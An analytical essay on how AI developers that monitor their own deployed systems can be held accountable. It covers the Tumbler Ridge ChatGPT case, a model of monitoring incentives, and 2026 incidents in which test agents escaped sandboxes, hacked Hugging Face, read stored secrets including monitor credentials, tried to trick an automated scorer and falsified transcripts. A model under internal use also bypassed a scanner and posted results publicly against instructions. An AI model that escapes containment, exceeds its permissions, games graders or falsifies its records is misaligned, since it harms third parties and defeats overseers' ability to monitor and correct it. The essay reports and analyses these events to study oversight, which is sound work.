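# Non-market accountability for AI developers that monitor their own deployed systems

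## What accountability means when a company watches its own product

An AI developer is a company that builds AI models and usually also runs them, as OpenAI runs the chatbot ChatGPT. Conversations with such a system pass through computers that the developer controls. Software scans the conversations for signs of misuse, and staff investigate what it flags. The company then closes the account, alters the model, calls the police or does nothing. This continuing work is called monitoring, and it covers misbehaviour by the system as well as misuse of it. It applies to every deployed system, meaning any AI system in real use, whether the users are the public, business customers or the developer's own employees.

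The firm that sells the product also polices it and decides what outsiders learn of the results. Customers can tell whether a chatbot writes decent code, but not how many threats its reviewers let pass last month, and investors mostly cannot tell either. Any outside discipline for this monitoring probably has to come from sources other than customers and investors, such as public authorities, outside assessors, professional codes, employees who speak out, company charters or published promises.

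People who want more of this discipline usually ask for "accountability", but Lechterman (2021) observed in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* that hardly any two commentators on AI use the word in the same way. Some use it to mean that everything about a system is morally justifiable, while others mean only that somebody can check an algorithm against existing law.

### The parts of an accountability relation

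Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, wanted to establish whether the institutions of the European Union answered to anyone. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) uses a narrower definition, treating accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or organisation that must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which might be a court, a minister, an auditor or a professional body. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

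Under Bovens's definition, publishing information is not enough for accountability, because nobody in particular has to scrutinise it. An actor that is free to give whatever account it likes, or none, is not accountable either. Some scholars would require only reporting and debate, but Bovens also included consequences, because the possibility of a sanction, even if never imposed, distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. Kun (2025) puts it more bluntly in *Can AI be Accountable?*: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." The stricter definition seems right for a company, which could otherwise explain itself at length and change nothing.

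Consequences can be mild or indirect. Bovens chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" partly because an ombudsman often has no power to punish but can still win redress for people. Bad publicity counts as a consequence, and so does a penalty that one body imposes after reading another's findings, as when a parliament acts on an audit office's report.

Bovens was writing about public bodies, whose power voters have delegated. His definition also applies to companies such as OpenAI, which voters did not elect, because it doesn't depend on delegation. A court, for example, can judge an official it did not appoint. Lechterman, following the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, distinguishes two kinds of accountability. In agent accountability, someone who has been given a task reports back to whoever assigned it, as an employee does to an employer. In forensic accountability, someone who may have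 done wrong answers for it, as a noisy neighbour does to others on the street. Lechterman illustrates the confusion between the two with the World Bank, whose critics and defenders talk past each other. The bank answers well to the governments that authorise it but badly to the people its decisions affect. A developer can be in much the same position when its executives report to investors every quarter but rarely to the people a missed threat might hurt.

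### One flagged conversation

A case from British Columbia, Canada, involving the public use of ChatGPT, shows each part of accountability either working or missing. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account for conversations involving gun violence. Staff reviewed the account, and the company closed it without telling the police. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar shot and killed eight people, six of them at the secondary school in the town of Tumbler Ridge, and then killed herself.

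**The actor** is OpenAI, but it is less clear who inside the company made the decision, a difficulty that Bovens calls the problem of many hands. The people suing OpenAI claim that two employees saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. Later complaints, which NPR covered in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), also allege that Chris Lehane's public relations team overruled the recommendation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the original decision. No court has tested either version. A forum can avoid the problem by holding the whole organisation responsible, as Bovens notes courts often do.

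When a developer runs its own chatbot, there is at least an identifiable organisation to hold accountable. By contrast, *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent in public use, in which nobody could identify the person operating the agent.

The case looks worst when it comes to **the forum**. As far as the public record shows, none existed for eight months, because nobody outside OpenAI knew of the flag. After the shooting, Canada's AI minister, the province's privacy commissioner, a federal court in California and the press all became forums at once.

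The duty to explain was weak at first. OpenAI's June 2025 privacy policy allowed the company to share personal data with authorities to protect the public but did not require it to, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). In February 2026 the AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the company's safety team to Ottawa to explain its threshold for escalating threats, as Osman reported in *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy* (2026). Two days after the meeting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote to him that reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral. She also described a second user account, which OpenAI had discovered only after the killer's name became public.

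**Questioning** went less smoothly. Global News asked exactly when OpenAI had changed its referral rules and got no answer. British Columbia asked for the chat records, and OpenAI refused, according to the province's attorney general (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). The privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents, and OpenAI asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). OpenAI could ignore a reporter without consequence, but to resist the commissioner it had to hire lawyers and persuade a judge.

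Solomon said after the meeting that "of course a failure" had occurred, according to Taylor's report *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge* (2026). The B.C. government (2026) also described a documented failure to notify law enforcement. But OpenAI had written the threshold for notification itself and maintained that the account fell short of it. O'Leary then told the minister that the company would refer the same account to the police today under its revised criteria. This case fits Lechterman's caution that accountability can be used to verify that someone has complied with a standard, but not to settle what the standard should be when people still disagree about it.

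Nine months after the shooting, the **consequences** are mainly promises and pending claims. OpenAI promised to set up a direct contact with Canadian police, get better at catching banned users who return, and periodically reassess its detection thresholds. Solomon also announced that the company would apply its new standards to old flagged cases, but a spokesperson did not specifically confirm this when asked by BetaKit, which reported the exchange in *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. Families, survivors, the province and the school district have filed a total of 41 lawsuits. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss all of them, arguing among other things that it had no duty to warn anyone, as McIntyre reported in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026).

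### Market and non-market mechanisms

An accountability mechanism is market-based when customers, investors or competitors impose the sanction by taking their money elsewhere, and non-market when anyone else imposes it. A judge's order to pay damages or a fine is therefore a non-market sanction, even though it also costs shareholders money.

Kun notes that makers of networking equipment submit to compatibility tests because nobody would buy a WiFi hotspot that connects to only some devices, and that the law requires car companies to let state-approved mechanics inspect their vehicles for roadworthiness. Kun thinks neither market nor legal pressure is yet strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable. Market pressure is even weaker for monitoring, because a ChatGPT subscriber never finds out what reviewers overlooked in a stranger's account, whereas the buyer of a bad hotspot notices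 when it fails to connect.

Whether market pressure counts as accountability depends on the definition. Lechterman lists market forces among the generic mechanisms of accountability, along with courts, auditors, whistleblowers and the press. They fit Bovens's definition poorly because he treats financial incentives as a form of control that need not involve any explanation to a forum. When a customer cancels a subscription, for example, the company loses revenue but doesn't have to explain its conduct to the customer.

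Some accountability devices have both market and non-market features. A developer may hire and pay an auditor, which creates a conflict of interest, while the audit serves people who are not buying anything. Such an audit is best classified by what happens after a bad result. It works as a non-market device if a regulator can act on the result, and as a market device if the only likely effect is that a corporate customer goes to a rival. Many audits will work partly in both ways.

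Reputation is harder to classify as market or non-market accountability. Publicity about Tumbler Ridge might lead subscribers to leave OpenAI, and it might also turn legislators against the company or make recruitment harder. These effects come from the same headlines, and nobody has a clean way to measure them separately. It seems best to specify which effect a claim about reputation relies on, because each fails under different conditions. For example, subscribers may stay because they have no better product, even while ministers are furious.

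### Three families of non-market device

Public oversight comes first because it has the strongest sanctions. Between them, regulators, courts, ministers and legislatures can fine a company, award damages, order changes to a product or compel the company to hand over documents. Bovens divides public oversight into political, administrative and legal accountability, and considers legal accountability the least ambiguous because courts work from detailed standards. However, an order does not guarantee compliance. British Columbia's privacy regulator, the OIPC, explains that courts can both enforce and review its orders, and a company with good lawyers may use the review to delay compliance.

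Professional norms rest on the judgement of peers. In an established profession, an association writes a code that binds its members, and a disciplinary tribunal can examine a doctor's conduct in a single case and strike that doctor off. The tribunal can therefore reach individuals, which a lawsuit against a company may not. Someone who reviews flagged conversations for an AI developer generally needs no licence, which leaves only the softer professional sanctions of colleagues' disapproval and damage to a career. The lack of licensing has already come up in the Tumbler Ridge litigation. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, invoked a California precedent that obliges psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. McIntyre reported that OpenAI's lawyers replied that neither the defendants nor ChatGPT are licensed psychotherapists.

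Mission commitments are purposes that a company has bound itself to serve, in its charter or in public statements. The forum is typically the company's own board, or a foundation that controls it, and the sanction is the board's power to block a decision or dismiss the chief executive. Bovens has no such category, though he said his list of forums was open-ended. Dismissal is a severe sanction in principle, but directors depend heavily on the managers they supervise to learn what the monitoring has found, and they may have no other access to the logs.

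Outside assessors gather and judge information, but someone else has to impose any sanction, so they fit within the three existing families rather than forming a fourth. An assessor who reports to a regulator belongs with public oversight, one who answers mainly to professional standards belongs with professional norms, and one who reports to the board supports the company's mission. The same applies to an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside the developer with access to its internal systems, records or staff.

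Published pledges begin as mission commitments. They include safety frameworks, in which developers state which risks they test and monitor for and what they will do if they find them. A pledge can become part of public oversight when a legislature gives it legal force or a plaintiff quotes it in court. British Columbia's complaint, for example, cites OpenAI's representations that ChatGPT was safe.

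### Who takes the surplus, and who can remove the managers

How far a company's mission can be relied on depends partly on the company's legal form. In an ordinary for-profit company, the surplus belongs to the shareholders, who receive it as dividends or as a higher share price. They also elect the directors, who appoint and dismiss the managers. The shareholders therefore have the power to replace management, and they gain when costs fall, including the cost of monitoring.

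A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh against shareholders' interests. The charter gives directors a reason, and some legal room, to spend money on safety that an impatient investor would rather keep. Shareholders still receive the profits and elect the board, and the charter gives the public no vote.

A nonprofit may not pay its surplus to those who control it, a rule called the non-distribution constraint. It can pay salaries, even large ones, and make a profit, but it must spend that profit on its purpose. Because it has no shareholders, no owner stands to gain from skimping on monitoring. But there are also no owners to hold the board to account, and in many nonprofits the board members choose their own successors, so a complacent board may face nobody with the power to replace it. Developers can also place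 a for-profit company under a nonprofit's control, so that the nonprofit's board can remove managers while outside investors share in the surplus.

### A test for any device

The parts of Bovens's definition that most often go missing when a company watches its own product reduce to three questions:

- Does the forum get information that the firm did not choose to give?
- Can the forum judge that information?
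- Can it impose a cost that the firm would notice?

An accountability device works only if a forum can get the facts, judge them and impose consequences. A forum that depends on the company's own selection of facts will tend to hear about failures only after they have become public. Judging takes expertise, a standard and some sense of proportion, because nobody can say whether reviewers were careless with one account without knowing how many similar ones they see. The consequences only have to be large enough to affect a decision such as whether to hire more reviewers. Bovens points out that actors who expect a bad verdict often adjust beforehand, so a device that works after the fact could also improve monitoring when no outsider is looking.

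Solomon's meeting with OpenAI does poorly on the first question because the minister heard what the company was prepared to tell him, although the pressure did lead to promises. The privacy commissioner's order would do better if it survives review. If the judge lets the lawsuits proceed, they could do well on all three questions, because a court can compel evidence, hear experts and award damages. Even then, the public might see little of the evidence. OpenAI wants the full chat history to stay sealed, saying disclosure could harm the police investigation. The province and the school district object that this would hide more than 4,000 pages, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), and have proposed blacking out only the sensitive parts. On December 17, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley is due to hear a request from the publisher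 of *The Wall Street Journal* to open the records.

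## How developers monitor deployed systems, and who discovered the failures of 2026

The Tumbler Ridge account went through most of the steps of monitoring, from an automated flag to human review and closure. Much the same sequence applies when the AI system misbehaves rather than the user. The steps differ in who makes the decision and how much outsiders can see.

### From the log to the public notice

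Monitoring starts with a record of what the system did. For a chatbot, this is the conversation. For an agent, a system that carries out long tasks by running commands and using other software, the record also covers each action and often the chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before it answers or acts. How much the developer can see depends on who is using the model. ChatGPT conversations run on OpenAI's own service, but when a business customer builds a separate product on a model, the developer may not know what the end users are doing unless the customer monitors them and reports back. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this problem and adds that privacy promises to business customers can stop companies from sharing information.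 Developers mostly avoid this obstacle when they deploy a model internally, because they control both the model and the workplace. Outsiders can read those internal records only if the company or a court lets them.

Software then searches the record, or the live session, for problems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the attack lists the safeguards on its commercial products. Some block dangerous cybersecurity requests before they reach the model. In Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI also recommends a mode in which a second model checks any action that needs elevated permissions. The second model either blocks the action or asks the user to confirm it, so customers do part of the monitoring. Anthropic uses a tool called Clio to study how people use its Claude models, but Rao and colleagues note that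 the tool cannot establish for certain what a user intended. Monitoring can also miss problems in a model that behaves differently when it is observed.

Who reviews a flag depends on the product. On ChatGPT, a member of OpenAI's staff reviews it. When employees use a long-running model internally, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can resume the work after deciding that the alarm was false, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Because that user wants the task finished, this seems a weak check on anything serious, though it probably keeps false alarms from halting a lot of useful work. Outsiders cannot see how many flags each reviewer handles or dismisses.

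When a developer takes away a consumer account, almost nobody except the account holder can see it. Rao and colleagues cite research that found little public information about how developers respond to breaches of their policies, or whether they give reasons and hear appeals. OpenAI adopted a stricter rule for agents in training and testing after the Hugging Face attack. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. The rule sensibly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, but it still relies on people to follow it. In August, OpenAI was still building tools to stop an evaluation when nobody answers the page.

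OpenAI's August report included plans to define how severe an event must be before staff escalate it to senior people, and to clarify who may pause an activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. The plan to clarify these powers suggests that they were unclear in July. Two bodies sit above the responders: the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group that makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI describes the committee as independent, but both bodies belong to the organisation that they oversee.

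Developers decide separately whether to tell victims or the police, and how quickly they do so varies a lot with the recipient. When OpenAI's staff found in early July that agents had exploited a flaw in JFrog's software, they told JFrog within about a day. Security teams have an established custom for reporting software flaws. No comparable custom covered the flagged ChatGPT account, for which OpenAI had written its own reporting threshold.

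The developer also chooses when to publish and how much detail to give. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the Hugging Face attack and promised a technical report. The Record noted that the company did not say how long its agents had had access before anyone detected them. Eight days after the announcement, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the two companies' disclosures. OpenAI published the full report on August 26. It runs to 37 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

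### Missing standards and metrics

An outsider who obtained a developer's logs would still struggle to judge them. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. It published its report, AI 800-4, in March 2026. The report lists what practitioners and researchers find difficult about monitoring deployed systems, so readers cannot tell from it how common each difficulty is.

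Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether the service stays up. Human-factors monitoring looks at how people and the system interact. Security monitoring covers attacks and misuse, compliance monitoring covers laws and other rules, and the sixth covers large-scale effects on society. The misuse and misbehaviour at issue here fall mainly under security and compliance. On compliance, attendees said that many organisations do not watch for breaches of their terms of service at all, even though customers can retrain some models to produce child sexual abuse material.

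There is no accepted standard for checking whether a company monitors well. One attendee said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Practitioners also had no agreed baselines for normal behaviour, or thresholds for how far a system may depart from them before someone has to review it. The public therefore learns almost nothing about how carefully a company monitors from a report that it flagged a million conversations.

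Outsiders would probably most want to know the miss rate, the share of dangerous conversations that a monitor fails to flag. Calculating it requires knowing which conversations were dangerous, and the research that Rao and colleagues cite found that such labels are often late, costly or unavailable. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the label came eight months after the flag. For most closed accounts it never comes, because closing an account does not reveal what the person would have done.

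Misbehaviour by the system itself should be easier to score, since the developer can replay the episode. OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which its long-running internal model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards, and reported that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions. The company gave no figures and graded the remaining misses itself, all as low-severity. One of them was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine if the command had not timed out. OpenAI also claimed that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach in the Hugging Face attack. That may well be true, but a monitor tends to look good when its designers test it on a failure they already understand, and the claim does not cover how many false alarms the same settings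 would produce.

Several of the gaps concern incidents. Workshop attendees did not know where to report misbehaviour by a model, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, or what the plan was once a monitor detected something odd. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "AI incident", each public database uses its own criteria, and no central body collects the reports. Attendees complained that existing efforts depend heavily on news coverage. There is also no mature system of identifiers for agents, which would help victims work out whose agent had attacked them.

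Giving outsiders more visibility would reduce users' privacy. The logs they would need to check a developer's work contain users' conversations, and Rao and colleagues cite a warning that even timestamps and details in an incident report could help someone identify a user. A developer can use privacy as an excuse to avoid scrutiny, but an honest developer would face the same problem.

### The Hugging Face attack

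Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents that attacked it were running in an OpenAI test of how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, using an evaluation called ExploitGym. No member of the public was using the agents. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. The other, a research model for internal use, drove most of the attack. Both ran with reduced safeguards in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet.

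OpenAI's staff had warnings well before the attack. Around May 26 an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and some agents reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were again passing messages through a shared server, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked that server offline. Responders investigating the next day discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, closed the flaws it had found, and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. Within about a day agents were back on the internet through another route.

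OpenAI said the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time how significant the message board was. It conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." Axios made the same point in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Between July 11 and 13 the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and ended it two days later with help from a Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), according to a *Wall Street Journal* account relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The Record reported that Hugging Face had also tried to analyze its record of more than 17,000 attack events with leading AI models, but complained that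 their safety filters blocked the analysis. On July 16 Hugging Face announced the breach without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

Just after noon UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert, this time about agents breaking into the company's own research infrastructure. Responders did not yet connect the alert with Hugging Face. They began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later. During that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had saved and called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident the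 next day.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI, gives a different account of the discovery. It says OpenAI claimed to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In OpenAI's timeline, its own alert on July 19 came before that contact. The two versions partly concern different events, since each company was the first to notice the break-in at its own organization. Hugging Face had announced its break-in three days before OpenAI's alert.

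The agents' behaviour during the attack is better documented than the staff's. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine it, and two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days on site. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on July 7 to 13. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. But roughly 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

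Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because ExploitGym's makers had accidentally included some broken ones. In OpenAI's own evaluations, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents looked for ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them. METR concluded that the attack grew out of this effort and seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers. The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts, which is a problem for any monitoring that relies on transcripts.

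METR acknowledged that its investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading, and that their data missed a small fraction of the activity. It also said that OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were outside its scope, so the account of who at OpenAI knew what on June 27 or July 5 relies on the company's own statements.

### Other incidents in tests and internal use

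OpenAI discovered the problems with its long-running model during limited internal use. The model kept trying when it met a restriction, where earlier models had given up. In one case it worked around a scanner that had blocked it from recovering other systems' private solutions to a problem. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack workspace. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but several outsiders had already seen it and used the idea in their own work.

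OpenAI paused internal access, added monitoring of whole sessions and later restored limited access. It gave no dates for the incidents or the pause. It published its account on July 20, the day responders linked other OpenAI agents to Hugging Face. OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention since access resumed several weeks earlier, but that statement covered the model's internal use, not the agents linked to Hugging Face.

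Anthropic looked for similar problems after OpenAI's announcement. It started reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, suspended those evaluations the same day, and had found three incidents by July 24, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. The earliest dated from April. The models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. During a test exercise with a fictional setting, each reached the real internet and treated the systems it found there as part of the exercise. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reported that they got in by basic means such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic notified the three organisations on July 27 and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. Two of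 the three had not noticed the intrusion, according to the headline of Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026). Axios reported that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing.

California alleges that OpenAI and third parties have identified more attacks by OpenAI's agents since July. Its complaint lists the targets as databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases that store sensitive health information. California attributes the attacks to the company's testing and development.

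### Who noticed first

| System and status | What happened | Who noticed first | Delay before the developer knew | Delay before outsiders were told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, first Tumbler Ridge account (public use) | OpenAI closed the account over conversations about gun violence and did not tell police | OpenAI's automated system | Short, as far as is known; the flag came in June 2025 | About eight months |
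| ChatGPT, second Tumbler Ridge account (public use) | A user whom OpenAI had banned held another account | OpenAI, once the killer's name was public | Until after the shooting of February 10, 2026 | Within weeks of the shooting |
| OpenAI's long-running model (internal use, and one internal evaluation) | The model got around security controls and posted results publicly | OpenAI, by its own account | Not published | At least several weeks; disclosed July 20, 2026 |
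| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face (test) | Agents broke into production servers and copied private code | Hugging Face | Nine days, July 11 to 20 | Hugging Face the same day, the public one day later |
| OpenAI agents inside OpenAI (test) | Agents gained administrator access and read 956 secrets | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Hours at most for the July 19 activity | 17 days or less; OpenAI described it at a conference on August 5 |
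| Three Claude models (test) | Models broke into three organisations' systems | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest | Three days for the victims, six for the public |
| OpenAI agents and foreign government health databases (testing or development, California alleges) | Unauthorised access or attack | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

OpenAI's monitoring did fairly well in public and internal use, where it caught the first ChatGPT account and the long-running model. Developers did worse when models under test attacked other companies, failing to notice for nine days in one case and about three months in another. A fairly simple explanation is that some of the least restrained models were running where OpenAI did the least monitoring. Developers remove safeguards from models under test to measure what they can do, and OpenAI admits that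 it had aimed its chain-of-thought monitoring mainly at internal coding rather than research workloads. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the prompt and software it uses for Codex in production could cut attacks on out-of-bounds systems to less than 1% of their previous rate. This evidence comes from only a handful of cases at two companies, though, and the second Tumbler Ridge account shows that monitoring of public use also has gaps.

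In two of the failures, people at OpenAI had some of the important facts but decided that they did not justify a stronger response. Staff had read the first Tumbler Ridge account, and responders had looked into the agents' message board two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders cannot easily judge how bad those decisions were, because a security team may see many odd alerts that come to nothing, and OpenAI has not published how many it received that month.

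Anthropic's case is different because nobody there seems to have looked for intrusions before OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review. Anthropic's transcripts had contained a record of the earliest intrusion since April, and staff found all three incidents within about a day of starting the review. OpenAI's disclosure came five days after Hugging Face, a victim, published a blog post on July 16. That post led to admissions by two of the largest AI developers within two weeks. OpenAI might have disclosed its incident without the post, since its responders found the stolen credentials in their own investigation. It is less clear what else would have prompted Anthropic's review.

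These are also only the incidents that became public. Developers presumably found and fixed others quietly, which would improve their record, and still others may have gone unnoticed, which would worsen it. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

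## Why a profit-seeking developer may monitor too little

Anthropic's search for intrusions by models it was testing was apparently not hard, yet nobody seems to have tried it earlier. That may have been an oversight, but it may also reflect what a for-profit company gains and loses by searching.

### The case for leaving it to the market

One view is that a company gains plenty from monitoring its systems. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked the public in 2023 how to make AI accountable, Chilson and Rinehart (2023) replied in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* that the agency had ignored markets, which they called "the primary source of accountability." A company that sells a bad product gets poor reviews, has to cut its prices and loses customers to rivals. Companies therefore spend money on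 quality without anyone ordering them to, and some pay for audits or certificates to win trust.

Chilson and Rinehart treat every kind of non-market accountability as an exception that needs a justification. They argue that before a government intervenes, it should identify a real market failure, show that its remedy would improve matters and count the costs. They warn that strict rules can shut out small competitors, and that a company may focus on formal compliance when it should be listening to its users.

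Insurers, investors and corporate buyers can also put pressure on developers. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) describe how insurers raised premiums on commercial buildings in places prone to natural disasters, and owners put on new roofs and made other improvements to get better rates. Cyber insurers similarly charge less to companies with good security and turn away some with bad security. A developer with sloppy monitoring might likewise pay more for insurance, fail a corporate customer's purchasing checks or deter an investor who examines the company closely before investing.

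Customer pressure probably works for some of what a developer monitors. A bank that runs its clients' records through an AI model has good reason to ask how the developer detects intruders, and it spends enough with the developer to insist on an answer.

### What buyers cannot see, and who gets hurt

Chilson and Rinehart accept that markets work less well when the seller knows much more than the buyer, or when a sale affects people who took no part in it. Both conditions hold for most monitoring. Subscribers learn nothing about monitoring by using a chatbot, and the developer may not know much more, because it lacks the standards and labels that Rao and colleagues describe as missing.

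The harm also falls largely on people who are not customers. The victims at Tumbler Ridge had no part in the killer's use of ChatGPT, and Hugging Face was not involved in the OpenAI test whose agents broke into its servers. Some customers would even pay for weaker monitoring, because they plan to misuse the system or dislike having strangers read their conversations.

Chilson and Rinehart reply that a market failure is also a business opportunity, and they point to new organisations that certify AI products. Certification could well help buyers who want to know how a developer treats their data, but it gives no buyer a reason to pay for strangers' safety.

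Liability insurance doesn't fill the gap either, because an insurer pays only what the law makes its customer pay. If nobody discovers a missed threat, or a court decides that the developer had no duty to act on it, the insurer loses nothing and has no reason to raise the premium. Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Andrew Freedman, the head of the organisation Fathom, argue in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that insurers cannot price AI risk until governments set clear liability standards. Tomei and colleagues point out that insurers also cannot easily inspect an opaque model, and that a fault in one widely used model could produce claims from many customers at once. Tomei and colleagues favour market mechanisms but don't claim that markets alone can protect society.

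### A model with invented numbers

A small model makes the size of the gap easier to see. It is only an illustration, and all of its numbers are invented.

Suppose that N harmful events would happen each year if a developer did no monitoring. Monitoring stops a share m of them, where m lies between 0 and 1, at a yearly cost of c·m²/2. The cost is quadratic because subtle threats cost more to catch than blatant ones, so each improvement costs more than the last. Each event that the monitoring misses does harm H to outsiders. Outsiders discover a missed event with probability q, and the developer then suffers a sanction S.

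Society bears both the harm and the cost of monitoring, which add up to N(1 − m)H + c·m²/2. A small increase in m avoids harm at the rate N·H and adds cost at the rate c·m. The total is lowest where the two rates are equal:

m = N·H/c

A firm that cares only about its own costs replaces the harm H with the sanction it expects for each missed event, which is q·S. It therefore chooses:

m = N·q·S/c

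Suppose N is 10 events a year, H is $20 million per event, c is $400 million and q is 0.1. The best level of monitoring for society is 0.5, which costs $50 million a year and prevents $100 million of harm. If the sanction is $1 million, however, the firm chooses a level of 0.0025, which costs $1,250 a year and stops an average of one event every forty years. The firm can choose this level without malice, because a missed event does $20 million of harm to other people but costs the firm only $100,000 on average.

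For the firm to choose 0.5, q·S must equal H, so the sanction has to be H/q, or $200 million. The firm pays for only one missed event in ten, so that payment has to cover the harm from all ten. The idea goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who showed in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that when catching offenders costs nothing, the penalty should equal the marginal harm the offence causes. When offenders often escape, the penalty has to rise in proportion.

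Becker also offered a reason why governments have often preferred severe punishments to frequent ones. Catching more offenders takes more police, judges and juries, while a harsher penalty seems to cost almost nothing. But he noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very severe. A court might well be reluctant to make a company pay $200 million for an event that caused $20 million in harm.

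The alternative is to discover more of the failures. If q rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the necessary sanction falls from $200 million to $40 million, which a court could more easily justify. Discovery matters even more for very large harms. An event causing $20 billion of harm would need a sanction of $200 billion at a q of 0.1, and increasing a sanction beyond what a company can pay adds no deterrence.

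### When finding a failure costs the firm money

So far the firm has paid nothing extra for the events it finds. Suppose now that it must report each one, and that every report costs it an amount R in lawyers, staff time, questions from regulators and bad headlines. The firm's choice becomes:

m = N(q·S − R)/c, or zero if that is negative

With R at $5 million, the $200 million sanction produces monitoring of 0.375, down from 0.5. The $1 million sanction produces none, because stopping an event saves the firm $100,000 on average and costs it $5 million. With these numbers, the firm monitors only if the sanction exceeds $50 million, and monitoring returns to 0.5 only when the sanction reaches $250 million.

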